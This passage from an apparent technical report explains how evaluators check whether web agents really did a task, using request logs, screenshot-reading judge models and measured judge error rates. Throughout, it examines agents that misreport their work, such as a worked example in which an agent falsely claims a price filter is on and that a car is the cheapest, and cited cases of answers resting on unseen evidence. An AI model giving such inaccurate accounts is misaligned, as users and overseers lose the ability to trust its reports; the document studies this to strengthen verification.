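| Cheapest | no car in stock passes the four tests above and has a price below car.price | False |

The last condition changes from "not shown" to "not met" because the stock database, unlike the record of the run, includes the $17,250 car.

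"All filters are applied" needs four separate tests against the event log:

- the last "filter_applied" event for fuel has the value "hybrid";
- the last one for year runs from 2018 to 2021;
- the last one for distance has a maximum of 50;
- the last one for price has a maximum of 20,000.

The first three conditions are true. The fourth is false because the log has no "filter_applied" event for price. If the check had also accepted "text_entered", the fourth would have been true, and the program would have confirmed the agent's false claim.

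If a complete event log has no event for the price filter, the site did not apply that filter. But if a seller left the fuel type blank, the first predicate in the table would be false even though the car may be a hybrid, so the program should return "not shown".

The fifth predicate can be much simpler on an imitation site with fixed stock, because the task writer knows which car is cheapest and can require the agent to select that car's identifier. On a live site, the identifier would be out of date as soon as somebody bought the car or a cheaper one was listed.

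If a filter is on by default, a check of the final state would pass an agent that did nothing. *Back to Basics* generates practice runs to train agents, and keeps a run only if the check fails at the start and passes at the end. That makes sense for training data, but someone reviewing a real search should not require it, since an agent is right to leave a correct filter alone.

### Successful runs that the checks reject

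Scripted checks can be wrong too, and the available audits suggest that they fail good runs much more often than they pass bad ones.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, audited the scripts that grade OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. The scripts passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 55.9% of 361 tasks, or about 202. People reviewed every pass and found no mistakes. They also reviewed the failures, and two annotators agreed that 34 were really successes, so the scripts had missed about one success in seven.

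Some of these rejections are hard to defend. When asked to change the Chrome browser's language to Korean, the agent used typed commands instead of the settings menu, and the script marked the task as failed. Another task was to identify the mountain in a photograph and rename the file after it. The script accepted names including "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg", but rejected the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". A third case is more debatable. Asked to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B, the agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C.

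Gan and colleagues found a similar problem on websites. They ran GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks in four different set-ups. In each set-up, human reviewers found between 9 and 14 successes that the automatic check had missed, for a total of 47 out of 239 successes, about a fifth. Common causes were answers in the wrong format, changes to the site that the final rule did not detect, and correct results followed by an incompatible final action. The reviewers looked only at failed runs, so the study could not have found runs that the check wrongly passed.

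*Back to Basics* provides the most direct comparison between request logs and a judge model. It graded 3,689 runs by ten small agents twice, once with programs that checked the requests in the server's log and once with a judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that saw the screenshots. The two methods agreed on 93.1% of task outcomes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The judge also received the request log, so the two methods did not use independent evidence.

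Where they disagreed, the judge was usually the more lenient. It alone passed 201 runs, and the request checks alone passed 52. To find out which grader was right, a person labelled 120 runs from an earlier version of the tasks without seeing either verdict:

| Verdicts | Runs labelled | Person's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders passed the run | 30 | Passed all 30 |
| Only the judge passed it | 36 | Passed 34 |
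| Only the request checks passed it | 24 | Passed 19 |
| Both graders failed it | 30 | Passed 3 |

When the judge and the request checks disagreed about a run, whichever had passed it was usually right. After adjusting for how common each kind of run was, the researchers estimated accuracy at 92.2% for the judge and 88.9% for the request checks. The margins of error overlap widely, so this doesn't establish that the judge is better overall.

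After the same adjustment, about 1% of the runs that the request checks passed were really failures, while about 16% of the runs they failed were really successes. The second figure is rough, because more than half of it comes from the three successes that both graders missed. Still, a pass from a request log deserves a good deal of trust, and a failure is a reason to look at the run.

The request checks did better on sliders and signatures. They matched the person's verdict on 98.4% of these steps, compared with 92.3% for the judge, though the sample had only 23. This is plausible for sliders, since a request contains the exact number, while a screenshot may show only the handle's position.

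The audit also found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary step. One check passed agents that joined a meeting without entering its passcode. The researchers had already tested their checks by confirming that each accepted a recording of a person doing the task. The checks were also meant to reject an empty run and an answer given without any action. A harder test is to cut a correct recording just before its last required step. In 182 such cases, the request checks and the judge each wrongly passed 6.

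A check can also require a particular route when only the result matters. *WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of WebArena, checks some tasks by looking for a specific request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that works through a site's programming interface instead. The agent could produce the right result without that request, so the researchers had to check the outcome instead of the request.

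Better scripts avoid some of these errors. *TimeWarp* ignores differences in capital letters, accents and spacing when it compares answers, treats "thirteen" as 13, and does not accept "100" as a match for "10". Its scripts agreed with a judge model on 99.87% of recorded runs, so formatting need not cause many rejections. However, the scripts check the agent's answer and would not detect that a filter was switched off.

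Wrong rejections also inflate the overclaim rate, because a successful run that the agent correctly declared finished counts as an overclaim if the script marks it as failed. In the UI-TARS example, if five of the 14 overclaims were such mistakes, the true rate would be 5.9% instead of 9.2%. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the runs marked as failed before concluding that an agent overclaims.

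### What an outside reviewer can capture on a live shop

Most of the records above are available only to the site's operator. Pysklo and colleagues point out that adding instruments to an application requires software that can be opened or modified, which rules out most commercial products. A shop also has little reason to show customers its logs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that because live sites keep changing, it is difficult to verify automatically that an agent succeeded.

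An outsider who controls the browser can still record much of what happens during a run. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites. For each run they saved a video, screenshots, the agent's messages, its browser actions and the traffic between the browser and the web. They also blocked the final request, which would have placed the order or sent the application, and saved its contents. Recording has to begin before the agent starts, because a user can't recover the traffic from the agent's reply.

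Apart from the final requests, the agents' browsers sent 177,687 requests of the kinds that can change data on a server, but 57.1% were for tracking and advertising, and 41.5% were security checks or requests that only read data. Another 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", but none of those the researchers inspected completed a transaction. Searching the traffic for such words is therefore a poor way to test whether an agent completed a transaction.

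A request of the right type does not always mean that the agent completed the task. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy two skincare products from the shop Soko Glam. The run ended while the agent was still typing the street address, but the checkout page had already sent a request that matched the expected pattern, with the address, city and phone number empty. A program that looked only for that pattern would have recorded an order. In another run, the same model filled a basket on the delivery service DoorDash and reasoned that "Both items are correct". The request that followed lacked the basket's identifier, and the agent never placed a valid order.

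Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having a person complete each task first and identify the request that matters. A reviewer can do the same for a filter. On the used-car site, they would set the price limit by hand, press Apply, and note which request the browser sends and where the number 20,000 appears in it. They would then look for the same request in the agent's traffic. It would be missing from the used-hybrid run. They should check the request's contents as well as its address, because some sites put the filter values in the contents.

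There is some evidence that captured requests help with checking filters in particular. Dong and colleagues recorded the addresses and requests from runs on live sites, kept only those that went to the site being tested, and removed random or irrelevant fields. They gave the rest to a judge model, along with the agent's actions and the final screenshot. This judge agreed with people on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for Xue and colleagues' screenshot-based judge using the same model. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the requests may not account for the whole improvement.

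Requests are much less useful for checking a requirement that the site has no filter for. If the user wants a car with a clean interior, or a cleaner who brings their own supplies, the evidence is in a photograph or a sentence on the page, which a person or program has to examine.

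## Checking the claims against screenshots with a judge model

Reviewers who can't access the site's records have only the trajectory to check. One person can't read thousands of runs with dozens of screenshots each, so evaluators often give the trajectory to a *judge model*, a language model used to judge whether the agent did the task. The designs differ mainly in which screenshots the judge is given and how much weight it gives the agent's own statements.

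### The WebVoyager judge

An early and still common design comes from *WebVoyager* (2024), which tested an agent on 643 tasks across 15 websites. Most of the tasks had no single fixed answer, because flight prices change and several products may qualify. People judged the runs first, and then GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them, but not the list of actions. It then judged the run a success or a failure. The agent could take at most 15 steps, so even a full set of screenshots fit into one request.

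*Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions. If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge should trust the screenshot. If the answer includes something that the screenshots don't show, the judge should "choose to believe the content". The instructions also forbid assumptions based on information outside the screenshot, and it is hard to see how a judge could follow both of these last two rules.

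In the used-hybrid run, a judge model that accepts any claim the screenshots don't mention would accept that the agent's car is the cheapest, because no screenshot shows the cheaper car on page two. Yet *WebVoyager* lists this mistake among its agent's failures. When the user wants the cheapest product, the agent may name a cheap one on the screen without sorting the list.

*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in web agents, still uses this lenient rule. It had a judge model assess shopping runs from the final answer and the last five screenshots, and told the model that it may believe details not shown.

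### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues saw two problems with the older judges. Some looked only at the last screenshot and missed what happened before it. Others took in every screenshot, which overloads the model when a run is long, and OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100. Their own judge, WebJudge, selects screenshots in three steps:

1. From the task description alone, a language model lists the key points that the agent must satisfy, such as a restaurant's location and rating.
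2. The model looks at the screenshots one at a time. It describes each one and scores it from 1 to 5 for how clearly it shows steps or evidence essential to the task. Screenshots that score 3 or more go forward.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots, the reasons for their scores and the full list of actions. It then returns success or failure.

WebJudge never reads the agent's final answer, because Xue and colleagues found that invented details in these answers often led the WebVoyager judge to pass failed runs. They also argue that a judge that mostly looks at web pages has fewer chances to favour text written by a similar model.

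A judge that isn't shown the agent's answer can still see some of the agent's own account. For Operator, the action list consisted of descriptions that Operator itself supplied. When Xue and colleagues tried WebJudge on runs from other benchmarks, they attached the agent's reasoning to each action. A note such as "price filter applied" could therefore reach the judge.

A judge that doesn't read the reply also can't check whether it is true. WebJudge should fail the used-hybrid run whether the agent claimed the price filter was on or admitted it wasn't working, so a reviewer still has to compare the verdict with what the agent told the user.

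Anyone who reruns WebJudge should check how many screenshots it passes to the last step, because Zhang and colleagues describe a cap of fifty, while Rosset and colleagues list five in a comparison table.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues' verifier, which they call the Universal Verifier, does read the final answer, and much of its design is meant to catch invented claims in it. It works in this order:

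1. It writes the conditions from the task alone and checks that they don't overlap.
2. It scores the conditions from the agent's text and actions, without any screenshots.
3. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to every condition.
4. It keeps the most relevant screenshots for each condition.
5. It extracts the evidence in each of those screenshots.
6. It decides which conditional requirements apply, and notes any assumption in the conditions that the screenshots disprove.
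7. It scores the conditions again, this time with the screenshot evidence.
8. It looks for side effects that the user didn't request.
9. It decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.
10. It classifies each failure and records the step where it happened.

The relevance scores form a matrix, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each condition. In one example, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. A screenshot from the middle of the run scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two conditions. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying it, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress towards the purchase. Agents usually work through a task in order, so high scores tend to shift from the early conditions to the later ones during the run. A judge that keeps only the end of the run loses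 the evidence for the early conditions.

Some rules reduce the number of screenshots further. If a condition has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. When two screenshots tie, it keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state of the page. This helps when an agent sets a filter correctly and then loses it by leaving the page, but only if the later screenshot scores as high as the earlier one. Rosset and colleagues describe the relevant screenshots as those "most indicative of success", so a screenshot without the filter could score low even though it shows that the filter is no longer applied.

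Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a step similar to evidence extraction in *EVIDENT*. Their judge first writes down the text and visual details in the screenshots, then matches them to the agent's claims and to a list of things the agent had to verify. With the same judge model and the same runs, the judge agreed with people in 89–97% of cases when it worked from the extracted evidence, depending on run length, and in only 58–72% when it worked directly from images.

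Extraction can also lose evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted notes left out the photo's visual details, so the later steps could not confirm the answer.

### Scoring with and without screenshots

Giving a judge model the screenshots can make it less likely to detect an invented claim. The judge may find related material on the page that seems to fit the claim and treat it as support, even though the agent had no basis for the claim. The annotator who credited an agent with listing normal-sounding UPS services made a similar mistake.

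This is why the Universal Verifier scores the conditions twice, once without screenshots to check whether the agent's text and actions give any basis for its claims, and once with screenshots to check the claims against the pages. If the scores differ, the verifier looks more closely for an invented claim. In the face wash run, the agent lost a point because it wrote "Caron" when the screenshots showed the brand name "Cardon".

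Suppose the verifier also scored the claim that the price filter is on in the used-hybrid run. The agent typed 20,000 and noted that the filters were done. Typing would be enough on a site that applies filters instantly, so the pass without screenshots might reasonably give credit. The second pass should remove that credit because the screenshots show labels for fuel, years and distance but not for price. If the screenshots had cut off the labels and the results, both passes might have given credit, and their agreement would not have shown whether the filter was on.

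When a screenshot and the agent's account disagree, the verifier goes by the screenshot.

### Process, outcome and cost

The verifier reports two main results. The *process score* measures how well the agent worked:

*process score = points earned / points available on the conditions that apply*

The *outcome* is a yes or no on whether the task is done. The process score and the outcome can differ when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. If a car site requires a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent clearly reports this, it can get a full process score even though the outcome is a failure. If the agent finds the right car through another source instead, the outcome is a success. If the screenshots contradict a claim, the agent loses process points and also fails the outcome.

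Side effects need a separate search because nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. In one run, the user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part on Amazon and AutoZone, but the agent put the part in a shopping cart. Such an action almost always makes the run fail on outcome, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness.

In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three conditions, the Universal Verifier selected ten different screenshots and made 65 model calls: 47 to score relevance, 10 to extract evidence and 8 for the other steps. By the same arithmetic, WebJudge would need 49 calls for this run and the WebVoyager judge one. With five conditions, as in the used-hybrid search, and up to five screenshots for each, the Universal Verifier's total could reach 80. The relevance and extraction calls can run in parallel, which reduces the delay, and a smaller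 model can score relevance, which lowers the price. The published breakdown doesn't include a call for classifying the failures.

For a steadier result, the verifier can repeat the second scoring of the conditions, the search for side effects and the decision on the outcome, then take the median process score and the majority verdict. Three rounds instead of one would add six calls.

### Five categories of claim

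The verifier places each of the agent's claims in one of five categories. This table illustrates them with invented examples from the used-car site:

| Category | What the screenshots show | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The opposite of the claim | Failure | "The price filter is on", although the labels don't include a price |
| Fabrication | No basis for the claim | Failure | "One previous owner", which no page mentions |
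| Omission | Too little, because the agent didn't look everywhere it needed to | Failure | "The cheapest match", after reading one of two pages |
| Supported inference from absence | No sign of something that isn't commonly known to exist | Success | "The site has no filter for battery warranty", after opening the full list of filters |
| Visual confirmation without explicit statement | A correct result that the agent didn't justify | Success | The reply doesn't mention the fuel type, but the listing says "Hybrid" |

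A contradiction counts as a contradicted claim, and fabrications and omissions both count as unsupported claims. For a reviewer trying to find out the truth, an omission indicates where to look next, in this case page two, while a fabrication gives no such lead because the agent may have made up the detail or remembered it from training.

When an agent reports that a feature is missing, the judge counts this as an omission if the feature is "commonly known to exist" and as a supported inference otherwise. This requires background knowledge, which the rest of the procedure is designed to exclude. An agent that reports "this site has no price filter" on a used-car site has probably overlooked the filter, since such sites generally have one. Two judges could easily disagree about a less common feature. A more reliable test is whether the agent opened the part of the site where the feature would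 be.

### Which screenshot settles each claim

Suppose the harness saved six screenshots of the used-hybrid run, and the agent opened the chosen car's page before it replied. The table gives invented relevance scores from 0 to 10 for two of the five conditions and for the claim that the price filter is on.

| Screenshot | What it shows | Car costs $20,000 or less | No cheaper match | Claim: price filter is on |
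|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label for fuel | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Labels for fuel and years | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Labels for fuel, years and distance; 64 cars | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 20,000 in the price box; the same three labels; still 64 cars | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | Results sorted by best match, with cars at $18,900 and $23,400 and a link to page two | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | The chosen car's page, with its fuel type, year, price and distance | 10 | 2 | 0 |

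Screenshot 6 confirms that the car is a hybrid of the right age, price and distance, but screenshot 5 shows why "cheapest" is unsupported. The missing label in screenshot 4 and the $23,400 car in screenshot 5 both contradict the claim about the price filter. Screenshot 3 confirms the claims about the other three filters.

The Universal Verifier builds its matrix from the conditions, and none of the five conditions here mentions a filter. With only the two condition columns, the verifier could drop screenshot 4, because screenshot 5 scores above 7 on both conditions and screenshot 4 scores below 5. The judge might still catch the false claim from the $23,400 car, but it would lack the clearest evidence. A reviewer should therefore add a column for each of the agent's claims after writing the conditions. Nam and colleagues similarly match both the required checks and the agent's claims to the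 evidence.

Even with that column, the rule about early screenshots would let the verifier ignore screenshot 3, which scores only 3. The judge would then have screenshot 4, which shows 64 cars, but nothing showing that there were also 64 before the agent typed the price. An unchanged count is evidence only if the judge has both screenshots, so for filters it is worth keeping the screenshot taken just before the change.

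If the judge receives only screenshot 6, it can confirm all the details of the car but can't confirm anything about the search. Under the WebVoyager rule, it would accept the claims that all four filters were on and that the car was the cheapest, and pass the run. A stricter judge would mark all five claims as unsupported, including the three true ones. Neither judge would detect that the claim about the price filter is false.

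Keeping fewer screenshots can also make a judge stricter. On a sample of 300 tasks, the *WebVoyager* judge passed 47.7% of runs when it saw only the last screenshot and 58.3% when it saw them all. On balance, the missing screenshots must have contained more evidence of success than of failure. A judge that sees only the end of a run can either miss a false claim or reject good work.

### Finding the step where the false claim began

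Once a judge has found a false claim, a developer will want to know which step introduced it. Liu and colleagues' AgentHallu benchmark defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. Applying that definition directly requires correcting a step and replaying everything after it. This is rarely possible on a live site, so in practice the reviewer has to reason about what would have happened.

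For each suspicious step, the benchmark's human annotators asked whether it introduced an error or repeated an earlier one, and they traced repeated errors back to their source. They also had a worked solution to each question, which a reviewer of an open-ended web search usually lacks.

A reviewer can follow the same procedure for a single claim. In the used-hybrid run, the reviewer would take "all filters are applied" from the reply and search the agent's earlier reasoning for the same claim. Suppose the agent wrote "price entered, filters done" just after receiving screenshot 4. That note would be the first false statement, and screenshot 4 already contradicted it.

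If the agent's earlier reasoning never mentions "cheapest", the claim first appears in the reply, and the step to correct is the decision to reply.

A missing action is hard to assign to a step because nothing looks wrong at the time. After the agent types 20,000, it could still press Apply on the next turn, so the omission becomes an error only when the agent moves on. This may partly explain why models in the AgentHallu study were so bad at locating tool-use errors, a category that includes missing actions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in tracking the environment's state from one action to the next.

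How the judge reads the record also affects how well it locates errors. Liu and colleagues gave three models either the whole record at once or one step at a time, stopping as soon as the model detected an error. Reading step by step raised the average share of correctly located errors from 24.3% to 36.6%, but nearly tripled the input. It did not make the models better at telling whether a run contained an error. It therefore makes sense to use the whole record for the verdict and then go through a failed run step by step to find the source of the error.

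Models are much worse at locating errors in longer runs. Three models located the error in an average of 29.9% of runs with up to five steps, but only 11.4% of runs with eleven or more. The benchmark's runs contain only text and average 7.6 steps, so a web run with 47 screenshots is probably harder. A reviewer should treat the step a judge names as a suggestion and look at the observations on either side of it.

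The Universal Verifier's last step gives each failure its own code and step number, so a wrong action is recorded separately from a false claim about it. In the used-hybrid run, the agent's failure to click Apply would count as "incomplete task execution". Its later statement that the filter was on would count as an "action contradiction", which Rosset and colleagues define as a case where the agent claims to have done something achievable but the evidence contradicts the claim.

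### Evidence that was never on screen

An agent can give a good answer without having seen anything that supports it. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, the user asked what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, and the agent replied that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. But the agent had only reached a page of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and none of its screenshots showed the statement. In another case, an agent on the course site Coursera recommended a data analytics programme as suitable for beginners without leaving the home page.

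To measure how often this happens, Nam and colleagues ran agents on 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. For each task, people had listed in advance what an agent would need to see to justify an answer. A judge then decided whether the task looked complete, whether the agent had seen the required evidence, and whether that evidence supported the agent's main claims. For the best agent, which uses Google's Gemini, 83.2% of the runs looked successful. These runs fell into three groups:

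- In 48.6% of all runs, the agent had seen the evidence, and it supported the claims.
- In 21.8%, the agent had seen the required evidence, but its answer went beyond it.
- In 12.7%, the agent had not seen the required evidence at all.

Three people reviewed 27 of the Gemini runs that the judge had placed in the last group. In 25 of them, all three agreed that required evidence was missing, so the judge wasn't just being too strict about these runs. The answers could still be true, because a model's training data may well include what WebMD says about burnout, though it can't include today's price of a used car.

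The evidence for a claim can also be missing from the screenshots, because many agents read a page's text too. WebJudge doesn't use accessibility trees, partly because some agents don't provide them and partly because of the cost. Nam and colleagues' agents received text along with each screenshot, but the judge extracted its evidence from the screenshots alone. If an agent correctly read a delivery charge from text below the visible area, a judge that relies only on screenshots could wrongly conclude that the agent made it up. A reviewer should therefore give the judge every observation that the agent received before asking whether a claim has support.

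Long runs create a similar problem, because the evidence may be in an observation that the judge didn't open. *AgentHorizon* (2026) distinguishes *direct judges*, which receive a fixed version of the record in one request, from *agentic judges*, which can use tools to look up any observation. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes an agentic judge that uses the agent's reasoning and actions to predict which steps contain the evidence for each condition. It looks at the screenshots from those steps and can fetch more if they are not enough. This is efficient, but the judge's first choice of screenshots depends on the agent's own account, so an agent that wrote "filters done" at the wrong moment could lead the judge to the wrong screenshot.

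### Why "not shown" must not become "met"

A judge that can answer only "success" or "failure" must choose one even when the evidence neither confirms nor refutes a claim. Under the WebVoyager rule, it chooses success. An agent therefore gets credit for any plausible claim about a page it never opened, and does better than an agent that opens the page and reports the wrong price.

*WebGym* uses the opposite rule. Its judge lists the claims in the reply and looks for each one in the screenshots, and the run fails if any specific fact is missing from all of them. This is much safer for a user, but like any scheme with two verdicts, it doesn't separate unsupported claims from contradicted ones. A judge that applies the rule literally might also reject "cheapest" after the agent has read both pages, because no single screenshot states it without a comparison of prices across the two.

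A third verdict avoids both problems. *PIXELRAG* (2026), a study of answering questions from screenshots of Wikipedia pages, has a judge classify a proposed answer as correct, wrong or impossible to verify from the images. These correspond closely to *met*, *not met* and *not shown*. A separate prompt has a model answer the question from the images without seeing a proposed answer, or reply that it cannot if the images don't contain the answer. A reviewer of a web agent could combine the two by first asking the judge "Which filters are active on this page?" and only then showing it the agent's claim to classify. That way, the claim can't influence the judge's first answer. The study did not test this on web agents, so how much it would help is unknown.

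Before settling on "not shown", the judge should search the rest of the record, because it may have dropped a relevant screenshot or failed to extract a detail. If it finds nothing, the verdict should stay "not shown", even when the claim is very likely true. If the judge marked "cheapest" as met in the used-hybrid run, nobody would have a reason to open page two.

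## Measuring the errors of the judge

Judge models make mistakes, and a reviewer who doesn't know how often can't tell how much to trust a passing grade. To measure the error rate, evaluators have people label a sample of runs as successes or failures, have the judge grade the same runs without seeing the labels, and compare the results.

### Why overall agreement is not enough

The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of runs on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. Agreement counts every error equally, but the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the judge fails a good run, somebody wastes time rechecking it. If it passes a bad run, such as the used-hybrid search, the user gets the wrong car and a false account of how the agent found it. High agreement can hide this second kind of error. When an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, a judge that passes everything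 agrees with people 90% of the time and catches none of the ten failures.

Evaluators should report two rates. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of successful runs that it fails. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) found that a judge could pass about 97% of successful runs and judge about 70% of all runs correctly, while still passing roughly half of the failed runs.

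A judge can look more accurate when its agreement with people is measured on single conditions rather than whole runs. On 120 runs from *OpenComputer*, a judge model matched people on 92.2% of the conditions but on only 95 of the runs (79%), because one wrong condition can change the verdict on a whole run. A programmed checker matched people on 113 runs (94%).

Judges can also be much too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, people found violations in 42 of 207 cases. The judge flagged 159, including 121 of the 165 in which people found no violation. An evaluator can't assume that a judge is lenient, or that it makes the same errors on a new kind of task.

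Human labels are expensive, so some studies use them selectively. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had two models from different companies independently label 150 runs. Two groups of people then separately labelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 from the 76 on which they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the models' shared label. If both models tend to accept the same false claims, the human labels can reveal those errors only in the sample of 30.

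### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to test judges of web agents. All of its runs come from the small agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. At least two outside annotators labelled each of 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' set of tasks on live websites.

The outside annotators practised on ten runs with known answers and then worked in two stages. In the *blind* stage, they saw the task, the conditions and the record of the run, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. In the *informed* stage, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The labels for these 106 runs are the majority votes from the informed stage, with a third person breaking ties.

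These are the error rates for the outcome, meaning whether the agent did the task:

| Judge | Model | FPR, 140 runs | FNR, 140 runs | FPR, 106 runs | FNR, 106 runs | Agreement, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 48% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 74% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 64% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 74% |
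| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 88% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects about a third of the successful ones. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence of success than a fail is of failure.

Rosset and colleagues built the verifier they are testing, which is a reason for caution. They repeatedly ran it on the 140 runs while improving it, so its 1% false positive rate there is probably lower than it would be on new runs. The 106 runs are a better test, but the annotators settled their labels after reading the verifier's verdicts and not those of the other judges.

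The second set also contains few successes. The published rates are consistent with 17 successes and 89 failures, so each success that the verifier misses adds about six percentage points to its false negative rate. That rate had a standard deviation of seven points over three repetitions.

### Whether a stronger model fixes the judge

Running the two older judges on GPT-5.2 mostly made them stricter. On the 106 runs, WebJudge passed 26% of the failed runs instead of 40%, but rejected 29% of the successful ones instead of 12%. On the 140 runs, its agreement with people fell from 72% to 64%. The WebVoyager judge improved more, especially on the 106 runs, where its false positive rate fell by more than half and its false negative rate rose only slightly.

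Some of Rosset and colleagues' tests suggest that their verifier's advantage depends on both its design and its model, although they credit only the design. When GPT-4o both wrote and scored the conditions, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failed runs among the 140, compared with 15% for o4-mini and none for GPT-5.2. The design does help when the model stays the same. The Universal Verifier had lower error rates of both kinds than the WebVoyager judge when both used GPT-4o, and than WebJudge when both used o4-mini.

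### Earlier results

WebVoyager reported that its judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks. Xue and colleagues later measured 78.7% agreement for that judge and 85.7% for WebJudge. On the 106 runs of CUAVerifierBench, agreement was only 48% for the WebVoyager design and 64% for the WebJudge design. This newer test used a different agent, and its labels had been revised by people who had read a strict verifier's reasons. Either change could account for much of the drop, so a judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing which runs and labels were used.

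*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest earlier test of judges. Six researchers labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. A second person also labelled a subset of the runs, and the two labels agreed 89.3% of the time. The study compared 12 judges mainly by *precision*, the share of the runs a judge passes that succeeded, and none reached 70%. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. Other audits have also found scripted checks too strict.

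A precision below 70% can't be compared directly with a false positive rate of 40%, because precision is the share of passed runs that were real successes, while the false positive rate is the share of failures that were wrongly passed. About 27% of all the labelled runs were successes. If that share also holds for the runs used to test the judges, the best judge, which used GPT-4o, wrongly passed only about 14% of the failures. Its precision was still mediocre because most runs were failures. Many of the failures were also easy to recognise. Rosset and colleagues point out that 707 of the 1,302 runs exceeded their step limit and 94% of those were failures, so a judge could get most of them right by noticing that the agent never finished.

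### From error rates to a success rate

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 30 of 100 runs. Applying the rates from the 106 labelled runs gives these expected counts:

| | WebJudge with o4-mini | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 30 × 0.88 = 26.4 | 30 × 0.69 = 20.7 |
| Failures passed | 70 × 0.40 = 28.0 | 70 × 0.08 = 5.6 |
| Total passed | 54.4 | 26.3 |
| Share of passes that are failures | 51% | 21% |

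WebJudge would report a success rate of about 54%, and more than half of the runs it passed would be failures. The Universal Verifier would report 26%, which is close to the true rate, partly because its errors offset each other. It misses about nine successes and wrongly passes about six failures.

For a better agent that succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, WebJudge passes about 78 runs and the Universal Verifier only 57. WebJudge's total is now almost right, even though it still passes 8 of the 20 failed runs, while the Universal Verifier passes about 2. WebJudge might therefore be the better choice for comparing agents here, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular run.

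Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. If one agent's true success rate is ten points higher than another's, WebJudge would show a gap of about 4.8 points, and the Universal Verifier would show a gap of 6.1 points.

### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the judge's total. The runs that a judge passes are the successes it recognises plus the failures it misses:

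*observed rate = true rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true rate) × FPR*

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

*observed rate = FPR + true rate × (1 − FNR − FPR)*

Subtracting FPR and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

*true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)*

For WebJudge's 54.4%, this is (0.544 − 0.40) / 0.48, or 30%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula works even if the labelled runs and the new ones have different success rates, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both.

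The formula fails if the judge is no better than chance. A judge that passes 40% of failures and 40% of successes makes the denominator zero, and its verdicts contain no information about which runs succeeded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the judge to pass successes more often than failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable well before the denominator reaches zero, because a small denominator magnifies every error in the other numbers.

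Those errors can be large. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Applied to the 100 runs above, with error rates estimated from 17 successes and 89 failures, the formula gives a range of about 14–54% for the Universal Verifier and 3–62% for WebJudge. If people labelled 106 of the agent's own runs without using the judge, the range would be about 21–39%. In a comparison of chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges did better than using the same number of human labels directly.

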